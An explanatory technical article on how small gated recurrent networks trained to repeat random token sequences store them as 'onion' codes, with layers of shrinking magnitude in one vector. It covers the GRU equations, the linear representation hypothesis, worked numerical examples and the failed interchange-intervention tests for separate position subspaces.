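# Onion representations of token sequences in small gated recurrent networks

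## The repeat task, gated recurrent networks and the idea of linear storage

An onion representation stores a sequence of symbols in a single vector. Each symbol keeps the same direction wherever it stands in the sequence, and the size of its contribution marks its position. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found this code in the smallest of the recurrent neural networks they had trained to repeat random sequences. The largest networks gave each position its own set of directions. The August 2024 study covers one task and one kind of network. It matters beyond that task because much research on the insides of neural networks assumes that they store information along separate directions.

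### Vectors, directions and subspaces

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence of tokens one at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and arbitrary symbols in this study. The network stores all its information about earlier tokens in its hidden state, a vector that it updates at each step. At step $t$, it looks up the token's embedding $x_t$ in a table that holds one learned vector per symbol. It then computes the new hidden state $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $h_0 = 0$ and $f$ is the same function at every step.

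A hidden state with $N$ channels (coordinates) is a point in $N$-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the channels, such as two units of channel 2 for every unit of channel 1. The dot product of a state with a direction of length one measures how much of that pattern is in the state. A subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions.

If a state has four channels, with the first token recorded in channels 1 and 2 and the second in channels 3 and 4, each token has its own two-dimensional subspace, and a researcher can overwrite the second token without changing the first. The subspaces need not line up with the channels. Rotating the whole space spreads each record over all four channels, but the records remain just as separate, and anyone who knows the rotation can undo it. Two vectors can also point in the same direction and differ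 only in length, and the onion code uses this property.

### The gated recurrent unit

The networks in the study use gated recurrent units, or GRUs. The design goes back to Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, who joined two recurrent networks: one compressed a sequence of symbols into a vector of fixed length, and the other expanded that vector into a new sequence. Four equations define a step of the GRU:

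$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ squeezes it into the range −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors channel by channel. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the biases $b$, which come to about 14,000 numbers at $N = 48$ and 6.3 million at $N = 1024$. (The published paper prints $h_t$ in place of $h_{t-1}$ in the first three lines, which would make the definition circular. The form above is the standard one, as in Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*.)

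The vector $u_t$ is the candidate, the new content computed at step $t$. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old state contributes to it. When the reset gate is 0, the candidate depends only on the current token, as if that token were the first in the sequence. The update gate $z_t$ then sets, for each channel, how much of the candidate replaces the old value. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares this gate to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. If a channel holds 0.8 and the candidate is −0.5, the channel stays at 0.8 when $z = 0$, becomes −0.5 when $z = 1$, and becomes $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.67$ when $z = 0.1$.

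Applying the fourth equation repeatedly from $h_0 = 0$ gives the state after the last input token, $h_L$, as a sum over the steps:

$$h_L = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{L} (1 - z_s)\right] \odot z_t \odot u_t$$

Each step's candidate $u_t$ enters the state with weight $z_t$, and every later step $s$ multiplies it by $1 - z_s$. The update gates therefore control, channel by channel, how large a trace each step leaves in $h_L$. They can close a channel abruptly after one token, or admit each new token with slightly less weight than the one before. The candidate depends on the earlier state as well as the current token, so it does not represent that token alone. Because every step takes a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, each channel stays in that range, and any code that relies on magnitude has to fit within it.

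The more widely used gated network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has a memory cell separate from the hidden state and an extra gate that controls how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. Csordás and colleagues chose the GRU because it has no separate cell, so a researcher who wants to edit the memory has one vector to edit instead of two. They also had in mind structured state-space models, newer recurrent designs that compete with the transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

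Choosing a GRU over an LSTM makes little difference to performance, at least on the music and speech data where Chung and colleagues compared the two and found no clear winner. It is harder to say whether results from a GRU generalize to other networks. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the onion code in an LSTM that repeats English words. They first had to join its two 128-channel vectors into one of 256 channels. They found that a speech sound's contribution shrinks with position but also rotates. Both their task and their network differed from those used in 2024, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the rotation.

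### The repeat task

In the repeat task, the network reads a sequence of 1 to 9 tokens and then outputs the same tokens in the same order. Each token is drawn independently at random from 30 symbols, so a symbol can occur more than once. A special marker after the last token starts the repeat phase. For the input *k c c a*, the network should output *k*, *c*, *c*, *a*.

The network uses one set of weights for both reading and repeating, whereas Cho and colleagues used two networks. Training ignores the network's outputs during reading. During the repeat phase, each token the network outputs becomes its next input (output feedback).

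Csordás and colleagues generated one million training sequences and trained for up to 40,000 steps on batches of 256, or about ten passes through the data. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1. They did five runs at each hidden-state size (48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1024) and tested on 5,000 sequences that were not in the training set.

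A network could not pass that test by memorising the training data, because there are about 20 trillion possible sequences of nine tokens and a million examples cover almost none of them. The rule against overlap also makes the test a little harder. There are only 30 one-token sequences and 900 two-token sequences. If all lengths are equally likely, a million training examples will include all of these and nearly all the three-token sequences, so the test must consist almost entirely of sequences of four or more tokens.

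The measure is exact match, the share of test sequences that a network repeats without mistakes. It averaged 0.95 at $N = 48$, 0.97 at $N = 64$, and 1.00 at every larger size. If mistakes are independent across tokens, 0.95 on sequences of six or seven tokens means the network gets roughly 99% of tokens right. So even the smallest network has a working method to explain.

Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network cannot look back at the tokens it has read, so it has to recover everything it will output from the single vector $h_L$. Any explanation of how it repeats the sequence therefore has to explain how $h_L$ stores it. Feeding each output back into the network adds no information about the remaining tokens, because the tokens are drawn independently, though it may still help the network use what $h_L$ contains. The independence also means that the network cannot guess a lost token from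 its neighbours, as it often could with a lost sound in English.

The hidden state has enough capacity for the sequence, so the difficulty lies in how the tokens are arranged in it. Nine tokens from an alphabet of 30 carry about 44 bits of information, and 48 channels in 16-bit arithmetic, which the study found sufficient for onion codes, have room for 768. The output layer is a single linear map followed by a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The tokens must be stored so that this layer gives the highest score to the first token at the first output step, the second token at the next, and so on.

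### The linear representation hypothesis

Most interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, would have started from the linear representation hypothesis to predict how a network arranges nine tokens in a vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the hypothesis its current form. A feature is a property of the input, such as the sentiment of a text. In a linear representation, each feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and the network's internal vector is a weighted sum, $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, in which the weight $x_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. In a familiar example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a vector near the one for *queen*.

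One reason to expect linear storage is efficiency. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of linear maps, and a linear map can pick out a feature along a known direction in one step. Elhage and colleagues granted that a network with several layers could store features in other ways and retrieve them, but thought this would generally be inefficient. That intuition is weaker for a recurrent network, which runs the same layer again for every token it outputs, so a retrieval method that needs several steps may require no extra computation.

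People usually state the hypothesis without saying how many features it covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions, from a strong form, in which "all (or the vast majority of)" them do. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and in a later review of the post regretted not expressing more confidence that the strong form was wrong.

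Later papers have tended to drop the parenthesis in the strong form. Csordás and colleagues take the strong form to be that all concepts have linear encodings, as do Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The change matters because a single counterexample refutes a claim about "all" concepts, while a claim about "the vast majority" can still be true despite quite a few.

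In the repeat task, the relevant features are the tokens at positions 1 to 9, so the strong form predicts that $h_L$ contains a separate subspace for each position. Each subspace would naturally span several directions, because a token has 30 possible values. Dividing the channels equally gives each position about five dimensions at $N = 48$, seven at $N = 64$ and over a hundred at $N = 1024$. Five dimensions is tight for 30 symbols but could be enough, since a linear classifier can separate 30 points spaced around a circle in two dimensions, though with thin margins. Separate subspaces were therefore a reasonable guess at every size, and Csordás and colleagues adopted them as their first hypothesis.

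The weak form makes no such prediction. It covers only "some" features, so either outcome is consistent with it. Lee and colleagues object to it for this reason and ask that anyone claiming linearity specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. In the repeat task, these are a GRU of a given size, the vector $h_L$, the token at a given position, and random sequences of up to nine symbols.

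### Probes and interventions

Two kinds of experiment can test the prediction, and they show different things. In the first, a researcher freezes the trained network, records $h_L$ for many sequences, and trains a separate model, called a probe, to predict one token, such as the third, from $h_L$. If a linear probe succeeds, the third token can be decoded linearly from $h_L$.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the result can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while linear probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%.

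An internal vector can be a weighted sum of feature vectors even when no linear probe can recover every feature's value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the weighted-sum property linear representation and the ability to recover each feature's value with a linear probe linear accessibility. They prove that accessibility is more demanding. If at most $k$ features are active at once, the number of neurons it requires grows roughly with $k^2$, whereas a non-linear decoder can work with a number that grows roughly with $k$.

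A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and criticize the literature for conflating them. Measuring the geometry of a state directly has the same limit. Momeni and colleagues found that directions turned with position, but they could not tell from their measurements whether the network relied on the turning, so they then edited the state.

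In an intervention of this kind, the researcher changes part of $h_L$, lets the frozen network continue from the altered vector, and compares the output with a prediction made beforehand. Suppose the network has read *k c c a*, and the researcher overwrites the supposed subspace of position 2 with the content it would have had for *f*. If the subspace is real and the network uses it, the output should be *k f c a*, with the other tokens unchanged. A success is much stronger evidence than a good probe score because it tests the network's own decoding. A failure may only mean that the researcher edited the wrong directions. It is evidence against separate subspaces only to the extent that the same search can find them in a comparable network that has them.

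## How one vector can hold a sequence in layers of magnitude

The onion code works much like place value in numbers. The two 3s in 373 are the same symbol, but the first counts for a hundred times as much as the second. To show that a vector can store tokens this way, Csordás and colleagues built a toy model and set its scales by hand. It is easier to follow than a trained GRU because its code doesn't have to be reverse-engineered.

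The model has a state vector $h$, which starts at zero, and a separate number $s$, the current scale, which starts at 1. For each token it reads, it multiplies the token's vector by $s$ and adds the result to $h$. Then it multiplies $s$ by a fixed ratio, $\gamma = 0.4$. The first token goes in at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and the ninth at about 0.0007. If $v(i_j)$ is the vector of the token at position $j$, the state after $L$ tokens is

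$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1}\, v(i_j)$$

To repeat the sequence, the model passes $h$ through a linear output layer and outputs the symbol with the highest score. That symbol comes back as the next input, and this time the model subtracts its vector. The scale jumps to −1 at the start of the repeat phase and then shrinks as before, to −0.4, −0.16 and so on, so each token leaves the state with the weight it had when it entered. (In the published equations the −1 falls on step $L+1$, which the repeat task assigns to the start marker. The arithmetic works only if the first returned token takes that step.)

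Training adjusts only the token vectors and the output layer. All five runs, each from a different random starting point, reached perfect validation accuracy. An onion code is therefore sufficient for the repeat task, and a single linear layer can decode it. The result does not show that a GRU would learn the code on its own, because this model has the shrinking scale and the change of sign built in. A GRU has to learn both and keep track of the current scale in the same vector that holds the tokens.

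### A worked example

Four symbols and two dimensions are enough to see the code at work. Let $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$, $c = (-1, 0)$ and $d = (0, -1)$, and let the sequence be *b a a d*. The state builds up like this:

| Token read | Scale | Added to the state | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| *a* | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 1) |
| *a* | 0.16 | (0.16, 0) | (0.56, 1) |
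| *d* | 0.064 | (0, −0.064) | (0.56, 0.936) |

The two numbers 0.56 and 0.936 now hold all four tokens. To recover them, take the dot product of the state with each symbol's vector, output the symbol with the highest score, subtract its vector at the scale for that position, and repeat:

| State | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Score of *d* | Output | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
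| (0.56, 0.936) | 0.56 | **0.936** | −0.56 | −0.936 | *b* | 1 × *b* |
| (0.56, −0.064) | **0.56** | −0.064 | −0.56 | 0.064 | *a* | 0.4 × *a* |
| (0.16, −0.064) | **0.16** | −0.064 | −0.16 | 0.064 | *a* | 0.16 × *a* |
| (0, −0.064) | 0 | −0.064 | 0 | **0.064** | *d* | 0.064 × *d* |

After the last subtraction the state is (0, 0).

At the start, *d* has the lowest score of the four symbols, because it points the opposite way from *b* and *b* is much larger. Its presence in the sequence can be detected only after *b* is removed.

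The same four tokens in the order *a b a d* would give a different state, (1.16, 0.336). All 256 possible sequences of four tokens give different states, which form a nested pattern in the plane. The first token determines which of four clusters the state is in, the second determines which of four smaller clusters inside that one, and so on. The clusters at each level are 0.4 times the size of those at the level before.

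The two copies of *a* lie along the same direction, so they merge into a single number, 0.56. The decoder can separate them by subtracting 0.4, the known scale of position 2, which leaves 0.16 for position 3. Csordás and colleagues illustrate the same point with the sequence *a c c d*, in which *c* enters the state twice at different sizes.

A well-known algorithm called matching pursuit also picks the best-fitting direction, subtracts it and repeats, but it would not recover the sequence here because it subtracts everything that lies along the chosen direction. From (0.56, 0.936) it would remove 0.936 of *b* and then 0.56 of *a*, leaving nothing, so it would return two items for four tokens. This breakdown describes the vector correctly, and someone who knew the scales could still work out that 0.56 is 0.4 + 0.16 and that 0.936 is 1 − 0.064, but the algorithm alone does not do this. Peeling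 does recover the sequence, because the amount it subtracts depends on the position and not on the state. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit in a tool for breaking network states down into features, and cites the onion finding among its reasons for looking beyond features that a linear map can read.

In both procedures, each step is simple and nearly linear, but what is left for the second step depends on which token the first step selected. *From Flat to Hierarchical* notes that the later features its tool extracts are a non-linear function of the original vector, even though each step applies a linear projection. The same holds for the onion code, where the state is a weighted sum of token vectors but decoding the tokens from it is non-linear.

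### How fast the scales must shrink

Peeling works only if the current token outweighs everything stored after it. Suppose that the current token has scale $s$. The later ones have scales $\gamma s$, $\gamma^2 s$, $\gamma^3 s$ and so on. In the worst case they are all the same symbol, so that their contributions add up along one direction, and their total is

$$s\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) < s\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

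The right-hand side is less than $s$ when $\gamma$ is below 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the combined magnitude of the later tokens is at most two thirds that of the current one, which leaves a comfortable margin.

Decoding can fail when $\gamma$ is above the limit. In the example, $\gamma = 0.6$ gives scales of 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216, and the state for *b a a d* is (0.96, 0.784). Together the two *a*s outweigh *b*, so the decoder wrongly outputs *a* first. For sequences of at most nine tokens the exact limit is about 0.501, but any ratio above 1/2 fails once the sequences are long enough. The ratio can vary, as long as each scale exceeds the sum of the scales after it.

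This derivation assumes token vectors of equal length that are either perpendicular or opposite, as in the example. Overlapping vectors require a smaller $\gamma$. Suppose there is a fifth symbol, $e = (0.6, 0.8)$, which lies between *a* and *b*. For the state (0.56, 0.936) it scores $0.6 \times 0.56 + 0.8 \times 0.936 = 1.085$, more than the 0.936 of *b*, so the decoder wrongly reads the first token as *e*, which isn't in the sequence. The worst case is now a *b* followed by a long run of *a*s, which brings the state close to $(\gamma/(1-\gamma),\ 1)$. For that state, *b* scores 1 and *e* scores $0.6\,\gamma/(1-\gamma) + 0.8$, so *b* scores higher only if $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1/3, which means $\gamma$ below 1/4.

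In the repeat task, overlap need not be a serious problem, because 48 channels have room for a perpendicular direction for each of the 30 symbols. The token vectors are learned, so training can keep their overlap small.

The output layer has a different problem because it must read every position with the same weights, although the ninth token is about 1,500 times smaller than the first. Shrinking the whole state does not change which symbol has the highest dot product, but the output layer also adds a fixed bias to each symbol's score. By the ninth token, even a small difference between two biases could decide the result, so the biases must be nearly equal or the weights very large.

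### From gates to scales

A GRU does not have the toy model's separate number for the scale, and it cannot keep adding vectors to its state. A long run of *a*s would push the toy model's first coordinate towards 1.67, while a GRU's channels stay between −1 and 1. Still, the update gate $z_t$, which replaces the old content when it is near 1, can produce the same code. (Dive into Deep Learning's *Gated Recurrent Networks*, a textbook chapter, uses the opposite convention, in which a gate near 1 keeps the old content.)

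Consider an idealised GRU in which the candidate is just the fixed vector of the current token and all channels share one gate value. In the sum given earlier for $h_L$, the token at position $j$ then has the scale

$$s_j = z_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1 - z_k)$$

Dividing the scale at position $j+1$ by the scale at position $j$ cancels nearly all the factors:

$$\frac{s_{j+1}}{s_j} = \frac{z_{j+1}}{z_j\,(1 - z_{j+1})}$$

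Setting this equal to $\gamma$ and solving for the next gate gives

$$z_{j+1} = \frac{\gamma z_j}{1 + \gamma z_j}$$

If the first gate is fully open ($z_1 = 1$), a ratio of 0.4 requires gate values of 1, 0.286, 0.103 and 0.039 for the first four tokens, and 0.0004 by the ninth. The gate values fall slightly faster than the scales at first, because opening the gate for a new token also shrinks everything already in the state.

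Run on *b a a d*, the idealised GRU passes through the states (0, 1), (0.286, 0.714), (0.359, 0.641) and (0.345, 0.576). The last is the toy model's final state divided by 1.624, the sum of the toy model's four scales. A GRU averages where the toy model adds, which keeps its channels within their range. In the GRU, the four tokens have scales 0.616, 0.246, 0.099 and 0.039. The ratio between successive scales is still 0.4, so peeling works as before with smaller amounts.

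Averaging makes the scale of the first token depend on the length of the sequence. The scale is 1 for one token, 0.714 for two, 0.616 for four and 0.600 for nine. The decoder doesn't need to know the length, however. If it always subtracts 0.6, then 0.24, then 0.096 and so on, it removes slightly too little each time, but at $\gamma = 0.4$ the leftovers never add up to more than two thirds of the last token's scale, so the last token remains the largest component.

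How quickly the gates close decides what kind of memory the state becomes:

| Ratio between neighbouring scales | Gates at positions 1 to 4 | What the final state holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 | A plain average of the tokens, with their order lost |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.333, 0.143, 0.067 | The limiting case for peeling |
| 0.4 | 1, 0.286, 0.103, 0.039 | The toy model's code |

Gates that close more slowly than those in the first row make later tokens larger than earlier ones, so a forward onion needs gates that close faster than 1, 1/3, 1/7, 1/15.

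A GRU could produce such a schedule fairly easily. Each gate is $\sigma$ of an input, and when a gate is small, lowering its input by about 0.92 multiplies the gate by 0.4. So the network needs something in its state that counts tokens and lowers the gates' inputs by the same amount at each step.

The idealisation leaves out several features of a real GRU. The $\tanh$ compresses large values in the candidate, and the reset gate lets the old state into it, so what the network writes for an *a* at position 3 can vary with the two tokens before it. The gate that scales each write also depends on the current token, so an *a* and a *d* at the same position could be written at different magnitudes.

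Finally, each channel has its own gate. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 1), and the ratio is 0.4 in the first channel and 0.2 in the second. At position 2 the token contributes (0.4, 0.2), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). A token keeps the same direction at every position only if the gates of all channels close at the same rate.

### The gates of a trained network

Csordás and colleagues plotted the update gates of a trained GRU with 64 channels as it read a sequence. All 64 gates close gradually and together. In a network with 1,024 channels, individual gates close sharply at different positions. The researchers got the idea of the onion code from the gradual pattern, after their search for separate subspaces had failed on the smallest networks.

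The onion code requires this pattern, and it is especially telling that the gates close in unison, since this keeps a token's direction fixed. But the plot is only suggestive evidence. It shows gate values as colours, and it is hard to distinguish by eye between gates that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which would lose the order altogether, and gates that fall fast enough for peeling. The plot also doesn't show the candidates, which could change direction from one position to the next while the gates close smoothly. The case for the onion code in trained GRUs therefore depends on the experiments that edit and decode the final state.

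Training produced this kind of decline in at least one gated network, the word-repeating LSTM of Momeni and colleagues. They measured how much the state changed with each speech sound. The change shrank with position in the trained network but stayed flat in three untrained networks of the same design. Nobody appears to have published the same control for the GRUs of 2024.

### Taking a token out again

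The network has to retrieve the tokens as well as store them. To reach the second token, it has to remove the first, but a GRU can only mix a candidate state into its current state and has no subtraction step.

The idealised GRU can remove tokens by mixing alone. After *b a a d*, the scale of *b* is 0.616. If *b* comes back as input and the candidate is now $-v(b)$, a gate of $z$ changes the amount of *b* in the state to $(1 - z) \times 0.616 - z$, which is zero when $z = 0.381$. The same step multiplies all the other tokens by 0.619, so their ratios stay the same and the first *a* is now the largest. Gates of 0.132 and 0.050 then remove the two *a*s, leaving *d*.

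The change of sign is awkward because the input for *b* is the same in both phases, yet the candidate has to be $v(b)$ during reading and $-v(b)$ during repeating. The start marker can leave a signal in the state that the phase has changed. But if the candidate merely adds that signal to the token's contribution, the signal shifts every token's vector by the same amount before $\tanh$ and does not reverse the vectors. Reversal requires multiplication, which the reset gate could provide because it multiplies the old state by a factor that depends on the current token. Alternatively, the network could keep a second set of channels for the tokens it has already output, and the output layer could count this second set negatively, though this would leave fewer channels for each set.

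Csordás and colleagues describe peeling as what their trained GRUs achieve once a token comes back as input. They support this description by manipulating and decoding the state, which gives evidence about what the state contains. They do not trace which gates and weights subtract the token, and this remains an open question even for the 64-channel network, whose recurrent part has only about 25,000 weights and biases.

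### Order of access

An onion code fixes the order of retrieval when the tokens are stored. For example, a linear map cannot pick out only the third token of *b a a d*. An *a* lies in the same direction at each of the first three positions, so the map's response to an *a* at position 1 is 6.25 times its response to one at position 3, and its response at position 2 is 2.5 times as large. The first two tokens must be peeled off before the third can be read.

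One decoding mistake can therefore make every later token wrong. If the decoder wrongly takes *a* as the first token of *b a a d* and subtracts it at full size, the state becomes (−0.44, 0.936). The decoder then peels off *b*, *b* and *c*, so the output is *a b b c*, which is wrong at every position. If each position had its own subspace, misreading the first token would not affect the others.

The code can also store the layers in reverse order. If the gates stay constant at 0.6, each new token enters at 0.6 and shrinks everything before it by a factor of 0.4. The state for *b a a d* is then (0.336, −0.562), with *d* on the outside, and peeling gives *d a a b*. A GRU with constant gates above 1/2 would therefore suit repeating sequences in reverse, and it would not need to count tokens while reading. Repeating them forwards is harder because the network has to make each new token smaller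 than all those before it.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that onion representations suit retrieval in the original order or its reverse and cannot serve as a general memory with arbitrary access. The repeat task requires only this kind of ordered retrieval. A network that must answer questions about, say, the fifth token, or compare two tokens stored far apart, may not use the same code.

Momeni and colleagues identify the onion code with the primacy gradient, a long-standing idea in psychological research on serial recall, in which earlier items are stronger than later ones. They suggest that it could also explain why people remember the beginnings and ends of lists best. The first item is stored at the largest scale and resists interference from later items, while the last is stored at the smallest scale but has no later items to interfere with it. They also note a weakness of a decaying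 scale, which is that late positions have nearly the same scale. In the toy model, the first two scales differ by 0.6 and the last two of nine by 0.001. A direction that turns with position, as they found in their LSTM, would provide a second signal where the differences in scale become small.

### Numerical precision

With exact arithmetic, a single vector could hold a sequence of any length. But computers round numbers, so it is surprising at first that the networks worked with bf16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning.

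A bf16 number keeps eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.0039 apart. The ninth token in the toy model has a scale of $0.4^8 \approx 0.00066$, about a sixth of that gap. If a channel already holds a value near 1, adding 0.00066 and rounding gives back the old value, so the ninth token is lost. The eighth, at 0.0016, is lost too, while the seventh, at 0.0041, is just large enough to change the stored value. A larger ratio does not help much. Even at 0.5, the limit for peeling, the ninth token's scale is $0.5^8 \approx 0.0039$, only one step between neighbouring numbers. In the 32-bit format, which keeps 24 significant digits, the same channel would have room for about 19 tokens at a ratio of 0.4.

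The gap between neighbouring bf16 values shrinks as the numbers get smaller, though, so the problem is less severe than it looks. Around 0.01 the gap is only 0.00006, so a contribution of 0.00066 spans about ten steps. Small contributions are lost only in channels where earlier tokens have already left large values. If every symbol had its own channel, rounding would erase a ninth token that repeated the first but would barely affect one that had not occurred before.

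Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network may use several redundant channels as an ensemble. The channels would have to differ, since exact copies would all lose the same token to rounding. A channel that holds a small value, or whose gate closes slightly more slowly, could keep a token that the others lose. The suggestion fits a GRU with 48 or 64 channels and only 30 symbols to tell apart, but the researchers leave open how many tokens such a code can hold.

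## Testing for separate subspaces, and why linear interchange interventions failed

Csordás and colleagues proposed the onion code after two linear explanations had failed. The first, suggested by the linear representation hypothesis, was that each position has a separate subspace of $h_L$. They tested this with interchange interventions, which run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and overwrite part of the base's state with the corresponding part of the source's state.

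### Building the test sequences

The procedure starts from the answer. The researchers draw a random target sequence and select some of its positions, each with probability 1/2. The base is a copy of the target with random tokens at the selected positions. The source is a copy with random tokens everywhere else. With positions 1 and 3 selected, a case might look like this:

| | Position 1 (selected) | Position 2 | Position 3 (selected) | Position 4 |
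|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | *k* | *f* | *c* | *a* |
| Base | *m* | *f* | *e* | *a* |
| Source | *k* | *d* | *c* | *g* |

Neither input contains the whole target. The network can output *k f c a* only if the swap transfers *k* and *c* from the source but not *d* and *g*. The selection also changes from case to case, and a sequence of nine tokens allows 511 non-empty selections, so the subspaces have to work in every combination.

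### Finding the directions to swap

Swapping individual channels can fail because position subspaces need not line up with them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes whether two bits are both 1. Its weights rotate the input by 20° into two channels, and the network answers "true" if the channels add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives channel values of −0.34 and 0.94, and (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first bit of (1, 1) into (0, 1) should make the answer true, but copying channel 1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers false. If the state is first rotated back by 20°, each bit has its own coordinate and the swap works.

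Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation by gradient descent. They tested it on a network that reads two pairs of objects and returns true when the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Swapping whole channels had the predicted effect in at most 73% of cases, while swapping after a learned rotation reached 100%.

Csordás and colleagues likewise learn a rotation matrix $R$, which maps the state to $N$ new coordinates. Its transpose $R^\top$ undoes the rotation.

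The search must also determine which rotated dimensions belong to which position. Geiger and colleagues had set the size of each subspace by hand, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced that manual search with a learned mask. The problem is larger with nine positions, because each dimension has ten options (one of the positions, or none), which makes $10^{48}$ possible assignments at $N = 48$.

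The solution is to give every dimension ten learned scores, one for each option, and choose with a Gumbel-softmax. This adds fresh random noise to the scores and takes the highest, so high-scoring options are chosen more often but the others are still tried. An all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient, so the training step computes the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth blend of the ten options and uses it to adjust the scores.

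The test assigns each dimension to at most one position, since otherwise swapping one token would disturb another. The subspaces can differ in size, because a network with limited capacity may do best to give more dimensions to the first token, which appears in every sequence, than to the ninth, which appears in one sequence out of nine. Some dimensions can stay unassigned, because the state may hold information other than tokens, such as the length of the input.

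Let $m$ be a vector with a 1 for every rotated dimension that belongs to a selected position and a 0 for every other. The edited state is

$$\hat{h} = R^\top\left[\, m \odot R\,h^{\text{source}} + (1 - m) \odot R\,h^{\text{base}} \,\right]$$

where $h^{\text{source}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the values of $h_L$ after the two inputs. The GRU then starts its repeat phase from $\hat{h}$ instead of its own final state. Training compares the output with the target and adjusts $R$ and the scores, using the same million sequences as the GRU itself. The GRU's own weights stay frozen. If they could change too, training might create the very subspaces it was supposed to look for.

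At $N = 48$ the search adjusts the equivalent of 1,128 rotation angles and 480 scores, few enough relative to a million sequences that overfitting is a minor concern. The final measure is exact match with the target on held-out sequences.

### The result for single tokens

The score was 0.00 at both $N = 48$ and $N = 64$, with no visible variation across the five runs at each size. The same procedure succeeded on the largest networks, so a simple bug does not explain the failure.

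Exact match is a strict measure, though. If each token had an independent one-in-three chance of being correct after a swap, the score on sequences of four to nine tokens would still round to 0.00. Output feedback can lower the score further, because one wrong token can cause errors in later ones. So the scores rule out clean subspaces that the search could find, but the swaps may still have had a systematic effect.

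The results are also slightly puzzling. The selection is sometimes empty, so the swap changes nothing and the network passes regardless of the rotation. That should happen in about 11% of cases if all lengths from one to nine are equally common, and in about 2% even if every held-out sequence has at least four tokens. The researchers presumably left these cases out.

### Pairs of adjacent tokens

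The single-token test assumes that the record of a token doesn't depend on its neighbours. This is far from certain in a GRU, because the candidate state at each step depends on the previous state as well as the new token. Csordás and colleagues' second hypothesis is that the network stores pairs of adjacent tokens (bigrams), which allows for one simple dependence of this kind. For *b c a d* it would store *bc*, *ca* and *ad*.

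Output feedback makes pairs useful because the network doesn't have to track its position in the sequence. After the network outputs *b*, that *b* comes back as input, and the network can retrieve the stored pair that begins with *b* and output its second member, *c*. Then *c* comes back as input and leads to *a*.

Pairs alone aren't enough when a token repeats. In *b a a d*, the pairs *aa* and *ad* both begin with *a*, so *a* does not determine the next token. About three quarters of random nine-token sequences contain a repeated token, and the GRUs get nearly all sequences right, so they would need a further mechanism. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this but do not specify the mechanism.

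The test must also change, because a token inside the sequence belongs to two pairs. To turn *b a a d* into *b c a d*, the swap must replace *ba* with *bc* and *aa* with *ca*. The source must therefore match the base immediately before and after the changed token. *b c a k* would work as a source, but *b c b d* would not, because it would supply the pair *cb*, which puts *b* at position 3, where the base's remaining pair, *ad*, has *a*.

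Because of this requirement, the researchers change only one token at a time. If they selected half of the positions as before, the swap would replace three quarters of the pairs on average, and the source would have to match the target at about seven of every eight positions. Copying nearly the whole source state would then look like a success.

The pair intervention scored 0.01 at both $N = 48$ and $N = 64$, which is no better than doing nothing. If the replacement token is drawn from all 30 symbols, it matches the original one time in 30, and an edit with no effect would pass in those cases.

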